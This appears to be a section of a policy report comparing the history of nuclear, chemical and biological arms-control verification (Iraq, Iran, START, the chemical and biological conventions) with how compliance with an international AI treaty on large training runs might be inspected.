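Iraq accepted these inspections and ran a secret weapons programme anyway. Some of the work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010). Iraq's agreement essentially confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the country. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the IAEA found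 about thirty sites of nuclear activity. Iraq had declared only one of them as containing nuclear material, according to the Washington Institute. An AI authority that inspected only declared data centres could miss secret work in the same way.

The discovery led to a thorough reform. The IAEA made the changes its existing powers allowed. In 1992, for instance, it changed how it obtained design information about new plants. It then spent several years on legal analysis, field trials and talks with governments. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some that hold no declared nuclear material. Mayhew (2023) describes the protocol as a reaction to Iraq, although other parts of the safeguards system anticipated threats that had not yet appeared.

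By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Even the protocol's broader rights don't quickly show whether a state has hidden sites. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. In 61 others, it could confirm this only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. An unfinished evaluation doesn't imply that a state is hiding something, but a government deciding whether to restart its own AI programme could not wait years for the result.

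Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure by the strengthened nuclear verification system, whereas the earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. According to Baker, the programmes that the earlier system missed were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. This is encouraging, but few states have tried to cheat under the stronger rules, and undetected failures would not be counted.

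### Iran after the airstrikes

Iran's case shows how inspections can break down after inspectors have gained wide access. An exile opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the terms (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Iran then began to reduce its compliance, and it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

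In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed that September on procedures for inspectors to return, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg when the bombing began. The agency's director general has said that this amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency can no longer say how much there is or where Iran keeps it.

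Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

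The strikes set the programme back by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would let members attack a forbidden project as a last resort, could face the same problem. A strike could wreck a data centre without settling whether copies of the model existed elsewhere, and the government that had just been bombed would be unlikely to help inspectors find them.

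### Americans and Russians at each other's bases

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would require some inspections on the ground. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Both inspection figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, not findings from seismology. Negotiators over an AI treaty would have to make a similar judgement about how large a secret training run could be allowed to go undetected.

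The first treaties limiting nuclear missiles relied mostly on satellites for verification. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspection, and Harack says new ways of verifying missiles helped make it possible. The two countries then applied inspections to their long-range missiles, which they cared about more. START I let each country station inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. According to Baker, the two governments also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

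Joint technical work helped settle a long dispute over verifying limits on nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured a method that times how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb, while the Soviets preferred seismic readings. The experiment let both teams compare these methods on the same explosions, so they had shared measurements instead of an argument about instruments. In 1990 the governments signed new verification terms, and the treaty came into force that December. Relations had also improved greatly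 under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the experiment was only part of the reason for the agreement.

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but warns that two decades would be too long for AI. The treaty's detection network now has about 300 sensor stations in operation, but the treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

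New START, the last American-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 with regular inspections and data exchanges. The two countries paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. It suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States revoked its inspectors' visas that June. President Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with missiles, as Wasil and colleagues point out. The joint commission meant to settle disputes had not met since October 2021. Both countries said they would still respect the numerical limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

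The inspections themselves had worked. A dispute over Taiwan could end AI inspections in the same way, even if the network taps worked well. A government that relied on those inspections would need to notice quickly that it could no longer monitor the other country, and decide whether to resume its own AI work.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Harack notes that states would not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. The convention's inspectors have since watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in July 2023.

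Challenge inspections, the Convention's remedy for suspected cheating, can begin at short notice. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused state can't refuse one, although the United States, as described earlier, claims the power to refuse under its own law. This is formally the strongest right of access in any of the five cases, but there is no public record of any member requesting a challenge inspection in the nearly three decades since the Convention took effect. When Syria, which joined in 2013, used chemical weapons, the organisation in The Hague investigated through fact-finding missions instead, and members later suspended some of Syria's rights.

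Governments may be afraid to request challenge inspections. That is at least as likely as the possibility that the threat of one is enough to deter cheating, which the record can't rule out. A request can expose an informant and lead the other side to demand an inspection in return, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent. The chemical precedent suggests that an AI authority should not rely on the challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft. It would do better to inspect many sites routinely or choose some at random, so that no government has to make an accusation first.

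### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members rely on consultation and what they choose to tell each other. The Soviet Union joined and secretly continued a large weapons programme, which came to light only when defectors described it.

Harack explains that governments accepted an unverifiable ban on biological weapons partly because the great powers did not expect secret violations to threaten them seriously. They thought these weapons less useful than chemical ones, and President Nixon reportedly reasoned that the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Few governments would be as relaxed about a rival's secret superintelligence project.

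Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues cite American concern about companies' proprietary information. Daley also cites disputes over biodefence research and export controls, and argues that the technology made them harder to resolve. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Convention still has no formal inspection process.

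All three complaints have close counterparts in AI. Companies want to protect their training methods, armed forces want to keep their projects secret, and China objects to American controls on chips. The biological case is therefore the most worrying of the five for anyone hoping to inspect what AI models are for, though it is less worrying for those who only want to limit the size of training runs.

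### Which nuclear tools would work for AI?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of 24 tools used by the IAEA could have an AI counterpart. The first of the three that Krawec discusses in detail is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check each item by hand. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build one without permission from any government or company, and Epoch AI's public records of chips and data centres already serve part of this purpose.

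Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating for how easily somebody could start it. AI companies already publish documents describing each new model's abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or the results of attempts to break their safeguards. Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating. The difficulty is institutional rather than technical, since companies know what they own but no international body can make them report it. The ratings don't measure how useful each tool would be to a treaty, which would need the hardware lists most.

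The IAEA's most familiar tools would transfer unevenly:

| Tool | In a nuclear plant | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | List the material and where it is | Work for chips, but inspectors can't easily confirm a list of models or algorithms |
| Seals | Show whether anyone has opened a container | Can show that racks stay disconnected or that nobody has used a spare cable port, but not what a working chip is doing |
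| Cameras | Show whether anyone has moved material | Can show that chips stay in place, but not that data has left through a cable |
| Inspections | Let inspectors measure the material directly | Let inspectors count chips and trace cables, but they need records or recomputation to learn what the chips did |

The IAEA's cross-checking would transfer well to AI. The agency compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and other information, such as satellite images and tips from intelligence agencies. An AI authority could compare a company's list of chips with the manufacturer's sales records and the inspectors' count, so a cheat would have to falsify all three consistently.

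### How AI differs from uranium

Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors add up the material that enters a plant, subtract what leaves, and investigate if the remainder isn't there. Uranium and plutonium suit this method because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. Inspectors could count chips the same way, but the method doesn't work for trained models. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

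American and Soviet inspectors visited missile bases and factories that their host governments controlled, whereas private companies lead in AI. International inspectors can work in private chemical plants, but a chemical company seldom stands to lose its main business if an inspector learns how it makes a product, as an AI company might. A missile silo also has only one purpose, while the same computing cluster may run a commercial chatbot and analyse military intelligence on the same day.

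Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall over those six years by a factor of

3⁶ ≈ 730.

At the sixfold rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, it would fall by a factor of about 47,000. A reform that took as long would come after the limits it was meant to save had become useless.

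AI is easier to verify than nuclear weapons in some ways. Many countries mine uranium, but a few factories make almost all the advanced chips, and it is much harder to build a secret chip factory than to dig a secret mine. Each chip that inspectors can account for also leaves fewer for a hidden project. Inspectors can rerun a sample of an AI computation months later, but nobody can rerun a nuclear test, so the scientists in 1988 had to install their instruments before the explosion.

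Baker weighs such differences and concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale training would be no harder than problems governments have already managed in controlling nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear power stations are, so disclosing where its data centres are would not be a greater sacrifice. Baker estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower. The conclusion depends on preparations that were incomplete in 2023 and still are, especially ways to check chips without exposing secrets. It also covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, not smaller runs or automated research on scattered hardware.

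### When governments opened their doors

Verification often improved after a scare. Baker traces serious negotiations on nuclear weapons to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the discovery that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon led to the Additional Protocol. An AI crisis might have the same effect if governments survived it, agreed on what had happened and still had time to act. It would have to be worse than July's attack on Hugging Face, which led to no new international inspection rights, but it would not have to be a catastrophe.

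Governments can do joint technical work before a crisis. In a modern equivalent of the 1988 experiment, American and Chinese engineers could each check a harmless training run in the other's country, with both sides' equipment connected to the same cables. They could use an obsolete model so that no company would risk a valuable secret. The experiment would show whether the methods work and what information they leak, and give each government experts who had seen the other side's equipment in use.

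The United States and the Soviet Union granted their most intrusive access when it was reciprocal. American inspectors could stand at the gates of a Soviet missile plant because Soviet inspectors could do the same in the United States. Inspections have not always required reciprocity. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers largely escape, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and some assurance that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons. Smaller countries might accept an AI treaty on similar terms, but China would almost certainly insist on equal access to American sites. The United States and China have never had a bilateral treaty for inspecting each other's weapons, so they would start without the decades of practice that Washington and Moscow had.

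Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one, and safeguards that first covered only research reactors later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker therefore recommends setting up an incomplete AI system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want it to. An incomplete system could, however, reassure people for too long, as the early safeguards did in Iraq.

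Harack sets out a pessimistic reading of this history, in which no agreement has ever significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. American-Soviet treaties limited nuclear arsenals only somewhat, and governments gave up chemical and biological weapons while the most powerful of them kept nuclear ones. Harack's more balanced reading is that a transformative technology sometimes makes governments consider arrangements that they would have dismissed before. But governments can consider an arrangement and still not accept it, as happened with the Baruch Plan. Even the 1987 treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, left both countries with thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets. A long halt to frontier AI would require the leading powers to give up something for which they may see no substitute.
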